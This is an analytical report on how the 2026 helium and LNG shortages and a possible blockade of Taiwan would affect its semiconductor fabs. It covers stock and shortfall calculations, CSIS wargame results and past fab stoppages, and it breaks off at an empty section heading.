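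By late November, some traffic had resumed. Qatar was on course to export 3.3 million tonnes of LNG that month, compared with more than 6.5 million before the war, and most of the tankers were sailing with their tracking systems off (The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026)). Producing more LNG should also produce more helium. But helium is shipped in special containers, not in gas tankers, so its exports may not have recovered at the same pace.

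### How large was the shortage?

Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world total of roughly 190 million. The shutdown removed about 5.2 million cubic metres a month, according to The National's *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026).

The shortage was smaller than that, because producers had spare capacity. Attaqa, an energy research unit in Washington, estimated effective annual capacity before the war at 206.7 million cubic metres and demand at 175.6 million, according to Algerie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium*. Without Qatar, capacity would be about 144 million, leaving a shortage of 32 million, or about 18% of world demand. On these figures, spare capacity could replace about half the lost gas. Kornbluth also expected about half to be replaced, counting a new Russian plant, a storage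 site in Germany and underground stores in the United States.

Not everyone could use the spare capacity. American and European sanctions bar Russian helium, and Russia sells most of its supply to China. Shipping caused a further delay. Liquid helium keeps for only 35 to 48 days in its insulated containers before it warms up and escapes through the valves. Kornbluth told Chan that about 200 of these containers, worth around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. Suppliers elsewhere might have had helium to sell but no containers to ship it in, so he expected the first weeks to be the worst.

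### How much of its helium did Taiwan buy from Qatar?

The most often quoted figure comes from *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), which reported that Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their "rare-gas imports" from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Hsiao compares Taiwan with other major buyers, and countries share only the first six digits of their customs codes, so his figure probably uses the six-digit code that contains helium, 2804.29. That code covers all the rare gases except argon, so the figure probably includes neon, krypton and xenon as well as helium.

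Taiwan probably relied on Qatar for between 70 and 90% of its helium. Barclays estimated that 69% of Taiwan's supply came from Gulf states in 2024, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*, and Qatar is by far the largest helium exporter among them. The share may have been higher in 2025. Qatar sells little or no neon, krypton or xenon, so excluding those gases from Hsiao's data would raise its share above 88%. The gap between the two estimates could reflect a real increase in 2025, or one estimate may be based on value and the other on volume. Estimates for South Korea also differ. The Korea International Trade Association puts Qatar's share at 64.7% in 2025, while Barclays puts the whole Gulf's share at only 55%.

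### How long would a stock of helium last?

Suppose a fab uses 100 units of helium a day and normally receives 100. It has a 60-day stock, or 6,000 units. If it loses 88% of its deliveries, 12 units a day still arrive and the stock shrinks by 88:

6,000 ÷ (100 − 12) ≈ 68 days

If other suppliers then replace half of the missing gas, 56 units a day arrive and the stock shrinks by 44:

6,000 ÷ (100 − 56) ≈ 136 days

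The 12% of supply that still arrives makes the 60-day stockpile last only about eight days longer, but halving the remaining shortfall would double how long it lasts. A fab in this position gains far more from finding new suppliers than from a slightly larger stockpile.

Real stocks may be smaller. Richard Brook, another helium consultant, said that chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, according to Tom's Hardware. If a fab lost 88% of its deliveries, that stock would last 48 days. The last shipments to leave Qatar before the war would have reached Asia around the end of March, so a fab with six weeks of helium and no new supplier would have run out in mid-May. A Taiwanese analyst said TSMC had enough for "several months".

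We can also use the formula to estimate how much of the lost gas supply fabs must have made up. Fabs were still running in early November, about 220 days after the end of March. For a 60-day stock to last that long, the daily gap could not have averaged more than 27 units, so new suppliers and lower use must have covered at least 69% of the lost deliveries. For a fab with a six-week stock, the minimum is 78%.

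### Warnings and results

Early reports warned that the helium shortage could disrupt chipmaking. In Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026), published in late March, consultant Cameron Johnson said companies might slow chip production and ultimately stop it. Tom's Hardware wrote that the shortage was weeks away from affecting fabs. In April, Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported that distributors were telling some customers to expect half their normal supply, and that South Korea had enough helium to last until at least June. Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* said chipmakers had more time, but warned of "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer.

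Some analysts disagreed from the start. Hutcheson predicted in March that chip sales would barely be affected. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) forecast in April that production would avoid severe disruption because chipmakers could outbid other users for helium and had reserves and recycling systems.

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors on 16 April that the company bought from several regions, held safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations (Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026)). In June, TSMC again said it expected no significant impact. SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. Samsung declined in March to discuss its stocks or its plans for other suppliers.

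Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. He notes that Samsung and SK Hynix had reported limited inventories, but says the reports did not seem to match events by May. SK Hynix's report is also hard to reconcile with its confidence. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older types of chips, reported no lost output, but expected its efforts to secure supplies to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

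Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions to production at the end of July. In October, Polar Semiconductor said one of its three helium suppliers was rationing deliveries, but it still planned to double its capacity. In early November, a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

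By early November 2026, no fab had publicly reported cutting output for lack of helium. The evidence rules out a large loss at TSMC or its main rivals. Listed companies have to tell investors about serious disruptions, and TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines ran full in the second quarter, when a six-week stock would have run out. Small cuts remain possible, since a company might never announce them. The professor in Marketplace was speaking from general knowledge, and Wang's word "broad" leaves room for local trouble. VAT, a Swiss company that makes parts for chip machines rather than chips, did report an effect on production as early as March.

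Gas suppliers' sales offer a partial check. *AI chip demand powers third-quarter growth at chemical, industrial gas makers* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that sales to chipmakers grew by more than 10% in the third quarter at Linde and Air Liquide, two of the largest industrial gas companies. Higher prices could explain part of that growth, and both companies sell many gases besides helium. But growth that large would be surprising if many of their customers' fabs had slowed down.

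S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* forecast little risk of an immediate shutdown, but expected chipmakers to shift scarce capacity towards their most profitable products. Chipmakers had strong reasons to favour AI chips in 2026 anyway, so such a shift would not prove that a helium shortage caused it.

### Why the fabs kept running

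Fabs' own stocks gave them time, but the calculation above shows that these could not have covered the whole period alone. Gas suppliers also had stocks. In Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, an analyst at the credit-rating firm Moody's says underground caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Linde opened one in Texas in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, about 16 months of Qatar's output, but it may have been far from full when the war began.

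Recycling reduces the amount of helium a fab has to buy. Hutcheson says TSMC's systems recover 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 80% has to replace twice as much as one that recovers 90%. If the fab in the example moved from 80% to 90% during the shortage, its daily need for new helium would fall from 100 units to 50. With 12 units still arriving each day, its stock would last about 158 days instead of 68. A fab that already recovered 90% before the shortage would not gain this extra time, because its 60-day stock would already be based on the lower use.

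Chipmakers could also pay almost any price, because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip and even a large increase is cheaper than stopping a fab. Spot prices, which apply to gas bought outside long-term contracts, had roughly doubled within three weeks of the shutdown and tripled by October, though estimates from March range from a rise of 10 to 15% to one of more than 100%. But Kornbluth puts spot sales at only about 2% of the market in normal times, and most contract prices had not moved by mid-March. The shock cost GlobalFoundries only half a point of margin, even though its chips are less profitable than TSMC's.

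Finally, suppliers gave priority to chipmakers and hospitals. Chipmakers use between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium. If the shortage was 18% of demand and all other users together cut their consumption by a little under a quarter, chipmakers could have had everything they needed. Because hospitals also had priority, the remaining users would have faced deeper cuts.

Other helium users did run short. According to CBS News, a University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium to cool the magnets in its research instruments was offered half of what it had used the year before. It found a second supplier, but that supplier then warned that it was about to run out, and the laboratory had to decide which machines to give up.

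### The turn to American helium

Much of the replacement gas came from the United States, whose helium exports rose by 70% after the war began. By mid-July it had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). This left Asian chipmakers dependent on another concentrated source. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, according to the state's energy authority, though another estimate puts Wyoming's share at a fifth of world supply, which would be just under half of US output.

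On 10 July, China banned helium exports with immediate effect. Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no end date and that China imports more than 85% of its helium. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), said it aimed to secure domestic supplies and would adjust the policy as the market changed. Caixin's *China Bans Helium Exports as Global Supply Crunch Hits Chipmaking Gas* (2026) linked the ban to the war and to Russia's own export controls.

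The ban probably took little gas off the world market. The five largest producers, which do not include China, made about 179 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, so all other countries together made only about 11 million. It did close one route, through China, by which other buyers might have obtained Russian helium. The ban may matter most as a precedent, because a country short of a material responded by keeping what it had.

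Chipmakers got through the helium shortage by finding new suppliers and outbidding other users, and both depended on open ports in East Asia. The same war disrupted Taiwan's imports of Qatari natural gas, but ships could still reach the island from elsewhere. A blockade of Taiwan would make American helium as hard to deliver as Qatari helium, whatever TSMC was willing to pay.

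## How long could Taiwan's fabs run if the island were blockaded?

Taiwan's fabs could probably run for about eight weeks if no ships reached the island, provided the government gave them priority for electricity and aircraft could still bring in materials. Coal would run out in the ninth week, leaving too little power for chipmaking. This estimate comes mainly from a set of wargames. The closest real test came in 2026, when Taiwan lost about a third of its gas supply and no chipmaker reported losing power.

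### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In law, a blockade is an act of war that closes ports to the ships of every country. A quarantine is selective, so coast guard ships might turn back some cargoes and let others through. Because China claims Taiwan, it could present even a heavily armed operation as domestic law enforcement, as the retired US admiral Scott Swift points out in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). An invasion would bring the fighting onto the island itself. The likely effects on a fab differ:

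| What a fab needs | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Continue by air | Continue only if aircraft can fly | Stop |
| Incoming materials | China chooses which to delay | Stop by sea, perhaps continue by air | Stop |
| Fuel | China chooses how much to delay | Stops, except for ships that get through | Stops, and power plants may suffer damage |
| Spare parts | Continue by air | Continue only if aircraft can fly | Stop |
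| People | Travel normally | Foreign engineers struggle to enter | Local staff may not reach work |

A quarantine could differ little from a blockade in practice, because shipping companies decide for themselves whether to sail. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), the full account of the wargames, reports that every shipping expert interviewed for it expected commercial lines to obey Chinese notices. Most shipping contracts also end war insurance automatically if fighting breaks out between any two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In one wargame where China used only its coast guard and other non-military vessels, 13% of the merchant ships reached Taiwan.

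China would have reasons to let some trade through. It supplies 37% of Taiwan's non-energy imports, and its factories need Taiwanese chips.

### Why eleven days of gas is not eleven days of electricity

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and TSMC alone used about 10% of the island's electricity in 2023, according to Maremonti (2026), in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Imported LNG fuels 40 to 50% of electricity generation, and coal fuels most of the rest.

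Taiwan's smallest fuel stock is gas, because it has to be kept extremely cold in special tanks. ChinaTalk's *Taiwan's War on Renewables* puts the island's stocks at about 11 days of LNG and 42 days of coal. Cancian uses 12 days of gas, 45 of coal and 146 of oil. The oil would last longest, but only 1% of Taiwan's oil goes to electricity. In Cancian's model, private generators that burn oil add about six percentage points to the power supply.

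After the gas ran out, the coal plants, wind turbines and solar panels would keep working. In Cancian's model, electricity falls to 73% of its normal level in the third week. That drop is smaller than gas's normal share of supply, probably because the model also moves coal from industry to power plants.

The gas could last longer than 11 days. The model starts with about 1,000 million cubic metres in storage, and power plants burn 397 million a week. If other users got none, the stock would last the power plants almost 18 days. If the plants also burned gas at half the usual rate, it would last about 35 days. But coal plants would have to burn more to make up the difference, so the coal would run out sooner.

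Shortages could also begin before the tanks were empty. Solar panels produce nothing on a hot evening, when people are still using air conditioning. Without enough gas plants to cover those hours, the grid operator would have to cut some users off, even if average supply for the week looked sufficient.

How long the fabs ran would therefore depend on whose power was cut first. In Cancian's model, chip and electronics factories keep their full power supply until shortages threaten people's health and safety. They lose no electricity when total power is at 60% of normal, 44% when it is at 40%, and 92% when it is at 20%. This order is an assumption of the model, not Taiwanese law. The study recommends that Taiwan expand its plans for sharing out scarce supplies.

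A government might ration electricity differently than the model assumes. Based on 2023 figures, TSMC needs about 10% of Taiwan's normal electricity production. If production fell to 24% of normal, Taiwan could still run TSMC's fabs, but they would use more than 40% of the remaining electricity. In the model, most of that power goes to homes and essential services instead.

A fab with 56% of its usual electricity would produce less than 56% of its usual output if it kept every building open, because cleanrooms need constant air filtering and cooling even when the machines are idle. Managers would probably do better to close some fabs completely and run the others at full power.

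### The Hormuz closure of 2026

The war that cut off Qatar's helium also stopped its LNG exports. In each of the previous two years, Taiwan had bought about 30% of its LNG from Qatar, another 30% from Australia and about 10% from the United States, according to Taipei Times' *LNG, oil supplies uninterrupted* (2026). The last cargoes to leave Qatar before the strait closed were due in Asia by mid-March.

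In early coverage of the closure, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that Taiwan had already secured supplies until the middle of May, although its headline said the closure was days away from crippling Taiwan's chip industry.

With 30% of deliveries missing, Taiwan's 11-day gas stock would have lasted about 37 days, until late April. On 19 July, about 125 days after the last Qatari cargoes were due, Taiwan's economics ministry said that gas stocks were above the legal minimum. Even if Taiwan had emptied its tanks over those 125 days, the stock would have covered a shortfall of only 9% of daily use, so replacement cargoes and lower consumption must have made up more than 70% of the lost gas.

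This fits a March forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expected Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to try to replace 70 to 90% of their lost Gulf supplies, according to LNG Industry's *Wood Mackenzie*.

Australia and the United States supplied some of the replacement gas, The Straits Times reported in April in *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from ‘major’ country*. CPC, Taiwan's state oil and gas company, also signed a contract for 1.2 million tonnes of American LNG a year. Qatar itself helped to fill the gap. By July, QatarEnergy had bought 33 American cargoes for its Asian customers, worth about $1 billion, according to Rashad, Kelly and Chow in *QatarEnergy buys $1b worth of US LNG in "good faith" gesture*. Thirteen of them were for Taiwan, more than for any other country, according to 聯合新聞網's *救急亞洲客戶！傳卡達能源向美買33船LNG 輸往台灣最多*. On Cancian's figures for gas use, that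 is roughly two months of Taiwan's normal deliveries from Qatar.

The replacements were expensive. Asian spot prices rose above $20 per million British thermal units (Btu) in March. At that price, a typical cargo of about 66,000 tonnes would cost around $65 million, more than twice the average value of QatarEnergy's American cargoes. Part of that gap is the cost of shipping gas from the United States to Asia. Maremonti notes that TSMC warned in April about higher energy costs.

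The disruption also lasted longer than CPC had hoped. In June the company said Qatari gas could start arriving in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). But in mid-September, Qatari shipments through the strait had still "all but dried up" (The Straits Times, 2026, *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG*).

The evidence that fabs kept their power is good but indirect. On 8 April Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive who chairs Taiwan's chip industry association, said its members were all right for the moment because of existing stocks. VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG* reports that he also asked the government to create strategic reserves of LNG and helium, and that the association backed nuclear power for the first time. He spoke a few weeks after the last Qatari cargoes were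 due, so his statement is weak evidence about the following months. However, TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines ran at full capacity throughout the second quarter, which would have been very difficult with repeated power cuts.

Taiwan could replace the gas because its own ports stayed open. A blockade would stop the Australian and American cargoes too.

### Gelsinger and the economics ministry

In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, said that completely cutting off Taiwan's energy would hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression did. He was speaking at the RAISE Summit, an AI conference in Paris (Yang 2026, *Pat Gelsinger*). He also said a fab that stops usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal (何 2026, *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險*). Earlier in the year he had warned that Taiwan had less than three weeks of LNG and should spend on energy resilience as well as defence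 (今周刊, *季辛格：台灣能源儲備不到3週 應加強能源韌性！*).

The ministry rejected the warning as inaccurate or too speculative. 聯合新聞網's *季辛格指中國大陸若切斷台灣能源 全球經濟比大蕭條還慘…經部回應了* gives the fullest account of its reply. The ministry said that almost no Taiwanese fab had stopped for more than a day because of an earthquake or typhoon in the past 25 years, and that spare generating capacity never fell below 6% in 2025 and was above 10% on 342 days.

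Gelsinger was talking about a complete loss of energy imports, which neither point addresses. After an earthquake, ships can still bring fuel. Spare capacity measures how much more electricity the power plants could generate if they had fuel, so a gas plant with empty tanks still counts towards it. The ministry's handling of the Hormuz closure was better evidence, but Taiwan lost only part of its energy imports then, and its ports stayed open.

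The three-week figure in Gelsinger's warning covers only gas, and coal would keep much of the grid running for several weeks more. The reports give no source for his 90-day figure for recovery, and fabs' records after past stoppages are a better guide.

### The CSIS wargames

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran 26 wargames of a blockade set in 2028. In 21 of them, the level of force on each side stayed fixed and the project's own staff played through 20 weeks. In the other five, which covered three to five weeks, outside experts could escalate or back down. (CSIS's launch presentation counts 19 fixed games instead of 21.) For each week, a model calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargoes affected Taiwan's electricity and industry.

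Gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. After that, the results depended heavily on how each side responded:

| Scenario | Electricity, as a share of demand |
|---|---|
| Chinese coast guard boards ships; Taiwan's forces stay in their own waters | Below 50% from week 9 |
| Chinese coast guard boards ships; Taiwan's navy and air force intervene | Never below 61%; conditions normal by week 14 |
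| China uses submarines and mines; Taiwan fights alone | About 80% for six weeks, then a third by week 10 |
| China attacks ships at sea; the United States escorts convoys | As low as 35%, later back to 100% |

Even in the second row, Taiwan would have several difficult weeks before enough ships arrived. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships achieving the recovery in the last row, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft. Fuel deliveries helped much less when China bombed the power grid.

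Chip and electronics factories did better than other industries in the model because they had priority for electricity. Other manufacturing fell by half in the third week of a complete blockade, when its materials ran out. Chip production could continue because Cancian assumes that the materials it needs are light enough to be flown in.

The study's greatest weakness for judging chip output is that its model does not track photoresist, specialised gases or spare parts. A shortage of any of these could stop a production line. The model estimates fab output mainly from the electricity fabs would receive, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

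The shipping results depend on guesses about how many sailors would run the blockade. In the main version, half of Taiwan's sailors and a tenth of the foreign sailors on Taiwanese-owned ships agree to do so, and Taiwan has two LNG tankers of its own. A better-prepared version raises these numbers and gives Taiwan and the United States five more tankers each. In the submarine scenario, these preparations kept electricity at 75% of demand after 20 weeks, but Taiwan lost more than 1,000 merchant ships. Crews seem very unlikely to keep sailing at that rate of loss.

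The model also includes power from Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025. Cancian puts the loss at about 6% of Taiwan's generating capacity. In March 2026 the government told the state power company to begin the process of restarting two nuclear plants.

A separate exercise, Energy Siege, examined something closer to a quarantine. Teams played out months of administrative delays, cyberattacks and disinformation aimed at Taiwan's fuel imports. According to Fox News, the exercise found that prolonged disruption of LNG imports could cripple the grid within weeks. This agrees with the CSIS result on gas, but "cripple" could mean anything from planned power cuts to a general blackout.

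### Water and air freight

Taiwan's water comes from rain, so a blockade would not cut it off. During a severe drought in 2021, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for cities and industry, and chipmakers brought in extra by truck. TSMC reported no significant effect on production. But pumping and purifying water takes electricity, so a fab's water supply would become less reliable as the grid weakened.

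Chips are so light that a few aircraft could carry them. A finished twelve-inch wafer weighs about 130 grams. The 165,000 wafers a month that TSMC aims to make at 3 nm would weigh about 21 tonnes before packaging, roughly half the load of one C-17 military transport. The difficulty would be finding airlines willing to fly and insurers willing to cover them, or persuading China not to interfere.

Flying materials in would be harder. Many of the gases and chemicals that fabs use are toxic or flammable, and Cancian says civilian aircraft would need special permission to carry some of them. Military aircraft could carry them instead, but they would also have to bring food, medicine and fuel for 23 million people.

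Aircraft could not replace fuel ships. Cancian estimates that keeping the population at bare subsistence would take 43,070 tons of supplies and 860 flights a day. This would use nearly all of the US military's large transport aircraft, and total electricity might still be only 20% of normal. Fabs would be unlikely to get enough electricity to operate.

### From the first day to the sixth month

The timeline below assumes that no ships reach Taiwan and that the government has made few preparations. "Measured" means a published count, "modelled" means a result from the CSIS model, and "guessed" means a judgement based on little data. The second electricity figure in each pair is a rough adjustment for the closed nuclear plant.

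| Time | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Taiwan has 11 to 12 days of gas, 42 to 45 of coal and 146 of oil | Measured |
| Day 1 | Commercial ships stop coming | Guessed, from interviews with shipping experts |
| Weeks 1 to 2 | Stocks keep electricity near normal and fabs run as usual | Modelled |
| Week 3 | Gas runs out; electricity falls to 73% of normal, or about 67% | Modelled |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | Fabs keep full power while other factories lose half their output | Modelled, with a guessed order of rationing |
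| Weeks 3 to 8 | Some fabs run short of materials or parts, sooner if aircraft can't fly | Guessed |
| Week 9 | Coal runs out; electricity falls to 24%, or about 18%, and nearly all chip production stops | Modelled |
| Week 21 | Oil runs out; electricity falls to 17%, or about 11% | Modelled |
| Week 26 | Fabs remain shut, but food supplies are still adequate | Modelled |

In the version with two extra weeks of fuel and early rationing, these events happen about three weeks later, with chip production falling by half in week 12 and most economic activity stopping in week 18. In another version, Taiwan has closed its nuclear plant and replaced some of its coal power with gas and renewables, and electricity meets only 18% of needs by week 8. Taiwan has already closed the plant but still burns a lot of coal, so its current situation is between this version and the main one.

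With a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks, eight weeks of full power would let a fab finish 40 to 57% of the wafers already in production on the first day. No wafer started after that day would be finished before the coal ran out, so managers who expected a long blockade would have good reason to stop new starts immediately.

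## How quickly does output fall after a stoppage, and how long does recovery take?

A fab that stops for three days can lose more than two weeks of output. The halt spoils some of the wafers inside, and the machines need testing before they can make good chips again. After recent earthquakes, fabs that kept their power had nearly all their machines running again within days. Fabs that lost electricity for several days took from ten days to more than six weeks to recover. A fire that burned 5% of one cleanroom reduced output for over three months. Replacing a destroyed fab would probably take at least three years.

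### Why a short halt costs more than its length

Some chipmaking steps have to follow one another quickly because a freshly etched or cleaned surface starts to oxidise in air. Engineers therefore limit how long a wafer may wait between these steps. A wafer also can't stay in a machine for long after processing, because its surface may oxidise or pick up chemical contamination, according to *ReflecSched* (2025), a paper on scheduling. *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems* (2026), which studies the transport system in a display factory, treats even ordinary storage queues as a risk to these time limits. In a power cut all the transport robots stop, and many wafers exceed their limits at the same time.

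Most wafers can survive a short stop. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis based on one fab's records, found that half of the products spent more than 70% of their time in the fab waiting for a machine. Many of these products could wait longer without harm. The wafers in most danger are those inside a machine or those waiting between two steps with a tight time limit between them.

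The air also has to stay clean. After the 1999 earthquake in Taiwan, the foundry UMC lost its main power supply, but backup generators kept the cleanroom's air, temperature and humidity within limits. UMC credited this with protecting most of its wafers and later estimated that it would scrap less than 10% of them, according to the notices collected in its *Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999).

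Machines need attention after a halt even if nothing has broken. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) describes parts of a fab where a machine that has gone too long without processing a type of product needs a test run before it can process that product again. After a complete shutdown, engineers have to requalify everything. The Dutch chipmaker NXP had to shut both of its fabs in Austin, Texas, each with just under 1,000 machines, during a winter storm in 2021. NXP reports that staff needed many days to power up the machines and several more to get them ready for production. They measured the particles on each machine, and a single particle could require a long search for the fault.

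NXP says losing power, gas or water for even a fraction of a second makes a fab's systems pause and forces a full recheck. In a planned shutdown, NXP normally takes about a week to idle a fab safely and two more weeks to restart it.

In a blockade, Taiwan's fuel stocks would give fab managers some warning before the electricity ran out. Unlike in an unexpected blackout, they could move wafers to stages where they can wait safely and then shut the machines down in order.

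### How much output a halt costs

The number of wafers in process equals the output rate times the cycle time, a rule known as Little's law. Suppose a fab finishes 30,000 wafers a month, or 1,000 a day, and each wafer takes three months. The fab then holds 90,000 partly finished wafers. If it stops for three days, it loses 3,000 wafers of output. If the stop also spoils a tenth of the wafers in process, it loses another 9,000, for a total of 12,000 wafers, or twelve days of output, before any time for requalification. If output then climbs steadily from zero to normal over ten days, the fab loses five more days of output, which brings the total to seventeen.

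The same sum works for other fabs:

days of output lost = days stopped + (share of wafers scrapped × cycle time in days) + days of output lost during restart

In a short halt, scrapped wafers can easily be the largest part of the loss. If a one-hour stop ruined a tenth of the wafers in process, this fab would still lose nine days of output. Advanced chips take 14 to 20 weeks to make, so a leading-edge fab loses 10 to 14 days of output for each tenth of its wafers scrapped.

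Deliveries to customers fall later than the fab's output, because wafers leaving the fab must still be tested and packaged. The thesis puts wafer fabrication at more than 75% of total production time. If three months in the fab are 75% of the total, testing and packaging take about one more month. Finished chips could therefore keep arriving for up to a month after the fab stopped completely, and stocks of finished chips would add a little more time. Scrapped wafers reduce the fab's output for up to three months, because each one leaves a gap when it would have been finished. If the fab loses 10% of its wafers, spread evenly across every stage, it delivers 10% less for three months.

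A fab can make up some of the lost output by starting extra wafers only if it has spare capacity, and TSMC's newest lines were full in 2026.

Companies rarely publish enough to check these calculations. TSMC has sometimes reported earthquake damage as "days of wafer movement" lost. SemiWiki explains that multiplying this figure by daily capacity doesn't give the number of wafers lost, because the measure combines machine downtime and scrapped wafers, averages them over the whole company, and covers movement through more than 300 steps.

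### Accidents since 1999

| Event | Damage | Reported loss | Time to restart | Time to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 (TSMC) | Power cut, some broken parts | 28,000 wafers; NT$2.8 billion of sales | Output at 20% on day 5 | 80% expected after 9 days |
| Tainan earthquake, February 2016 (TSMC) | Shaken machines | About 100,000 wafers late at the worst-hit fab | Not reported | Deliveries 10 to 50 days late at that fab |
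| Texas freeze, February 2021 (Samsung) | Power and water cut | 71,000 wafers affected; 300 to 400 billion won | About 4 weeks | 90% after about 6 weeks |
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | 23 machines, soot | About a quarter of work in process; ¥13 billion of sales a month | 29 days | 97 days |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, January 2022 | Contaminated material | About 7 exabytes of memory at Western Digital alone | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks, with output still rising afterwards |
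| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 (TSMC) | Shaken machines | NT$3 billion after insurance | Over 70% of machines within 10 hours | All machines by the end of day 3 |
| Tainan earthquake, January 2025 (TSMC) | Shaken machines | NT$5.3 billion after insurance | Not reported | A few days |

The loss figures measure different things. TSMC's 1999 figure is for missed sales, while those for 2024 and 2025 are costs that insurance did not cover. Samsung's count of 71,000 "affected" wafers may include some that it could have saved or had not yet started. The recovery times also measure different things, because a fab can have all its machines running and still be weeks behind on deliveries.

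### Interrupted power and materials

The best-documented power loss at Taiwan's fabs followed the earthquake of 21 September 1999. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC had 25% of its usual electricity on the third day and full power on the fifth, when wafer production was at 20%. It puts production at 90% on the eighth day, but that figure is probably the share of equipment released for production. TSMC (1999) said on 28 September that it had released 90% of its equipment and expected wafer movement to reach 80% by the end of the month.

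UMC returned to full production after about ten days. It estimated that its main company would lose 25% of its revenue in September and 12.5% in October, or about eleven days of sales in total.

After the earthquake, UMC said the government was restoring electricity to the public first, so the company could not say when its fabs would restart. TSMC's president described a much longer disruption in a press interview, but TSMC (1999) explained that he meant a worst case in which full power did not return in time. The state power company then restored normal supply to the whole science park within a week of the earthquake.

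Texas made the same choice in February 2021, when the storm left millions of people without power. NXP learned that its electricity would go to the community, and the state also ordered other chipmakers to halt, according to The Korea Times (2021). These two cases cast doubt on the CSIS model's assumption that Taiwan's chip factories would get priority for electricity. The government might choose differently now, because chips are far more important to Taiwan's economy than they were in 1999. If it doesn't, the fabs could lose power several weeks earlier than the model suggests.

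Samsung's Austin fab shut down for about four weeks and was back to 90% of normal production by 31 March, about six weeks after the power cut. A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* said the company had time to prepare and recovered earlier than it expected. Even so, the shutdown was the longest at any Samsung chip plant.

Losing power can physically damage a fab, as it did at NXP. The company's cleanrooms normally stay within one degree of a set temperature, but without heating, copper pipes froze and burst. Workers had to cut out ruined air-handling units and lift them through a hole in the roof with a crane. The power went off on 15 February, staff began returning to the cleanrooms on 27 February, and by mid-March NXP had resumed only initial operations. Taiwan's fabs would be very unlikely to freeze, but during a long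 blackout warm, humid air could corrode their equipment. Backup generators might prevent this for a while. Taiwan stocks much more oil than gas, but hospitals and water pumps would also need generator fuel.

Bad materials can stop a fab, just as a power cut can. In late January 2022, a contaminated material disrupted production of flash memory, which is used in phones and solid-state drives, at plants that Kioxia and Western Digital jointly run in Yokkaichi and Kitakami. The two towns are some 600 km apart, but that distance gave no protection against a fault in something both plants used. Western Digital (2022) initially estimated its loss at 6.5 exabytes (6.5 billion gigabytes) or more.

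*Kioxia's production returns to normal after contamination* (Evertiq, 2022) reports that Kioxia said the plants returned to normal operations in late February. But Western Digital expected output to keep rising until June. *Chemical contamination at Kioxia, Western Digital NAND fabs cleaned up* (Blocks and Files, 2022) reports that Western Digital also raised its estimate of the loss to about 7 exabytes, or 29% of a recent quarter's output. That equals about 26 days of production. Armstrong (2022) says the plants closed for two weeks, so Western Digital lost nearly twice as much output as it would have from the closure alone. Scrapped wafers and a slow restart probably account for most of the rest, as in the worked example.

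Armstrong also cites an estimate that the accident cut flash memory output by 13% in the first quarter but by only about 3% over the year. A loss that looks severe in one quarter can be modest over a year if the plants recover fully.

Contamination does the most harm when nobody notices it. TSMC (2019) reported that a foreign polymer in a batch of photoresist had damaged wafers on its 12 and 16 nm processes in Tainan. Engineers found the problem only when yields fell, after the fab had already used the photoresist on many wafers. TSMC decided to scrap more of them than it had first estimated.

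Pat Gelsinger has claimed that a stopped fab needs at least 90 days to return to normal. That is too long for a power cut of a few days, since UMC took about ten days and Samsung about six weeks to reach 90% of normal output. It could be right for a blockade, which might cut power for months, as none of these accidents did. Taiwan's economics ministry replied by citing a 25-year record of short stoppages, but that record begins about two years after the 1999 earthquake and so excludes it.

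### Damaged machines

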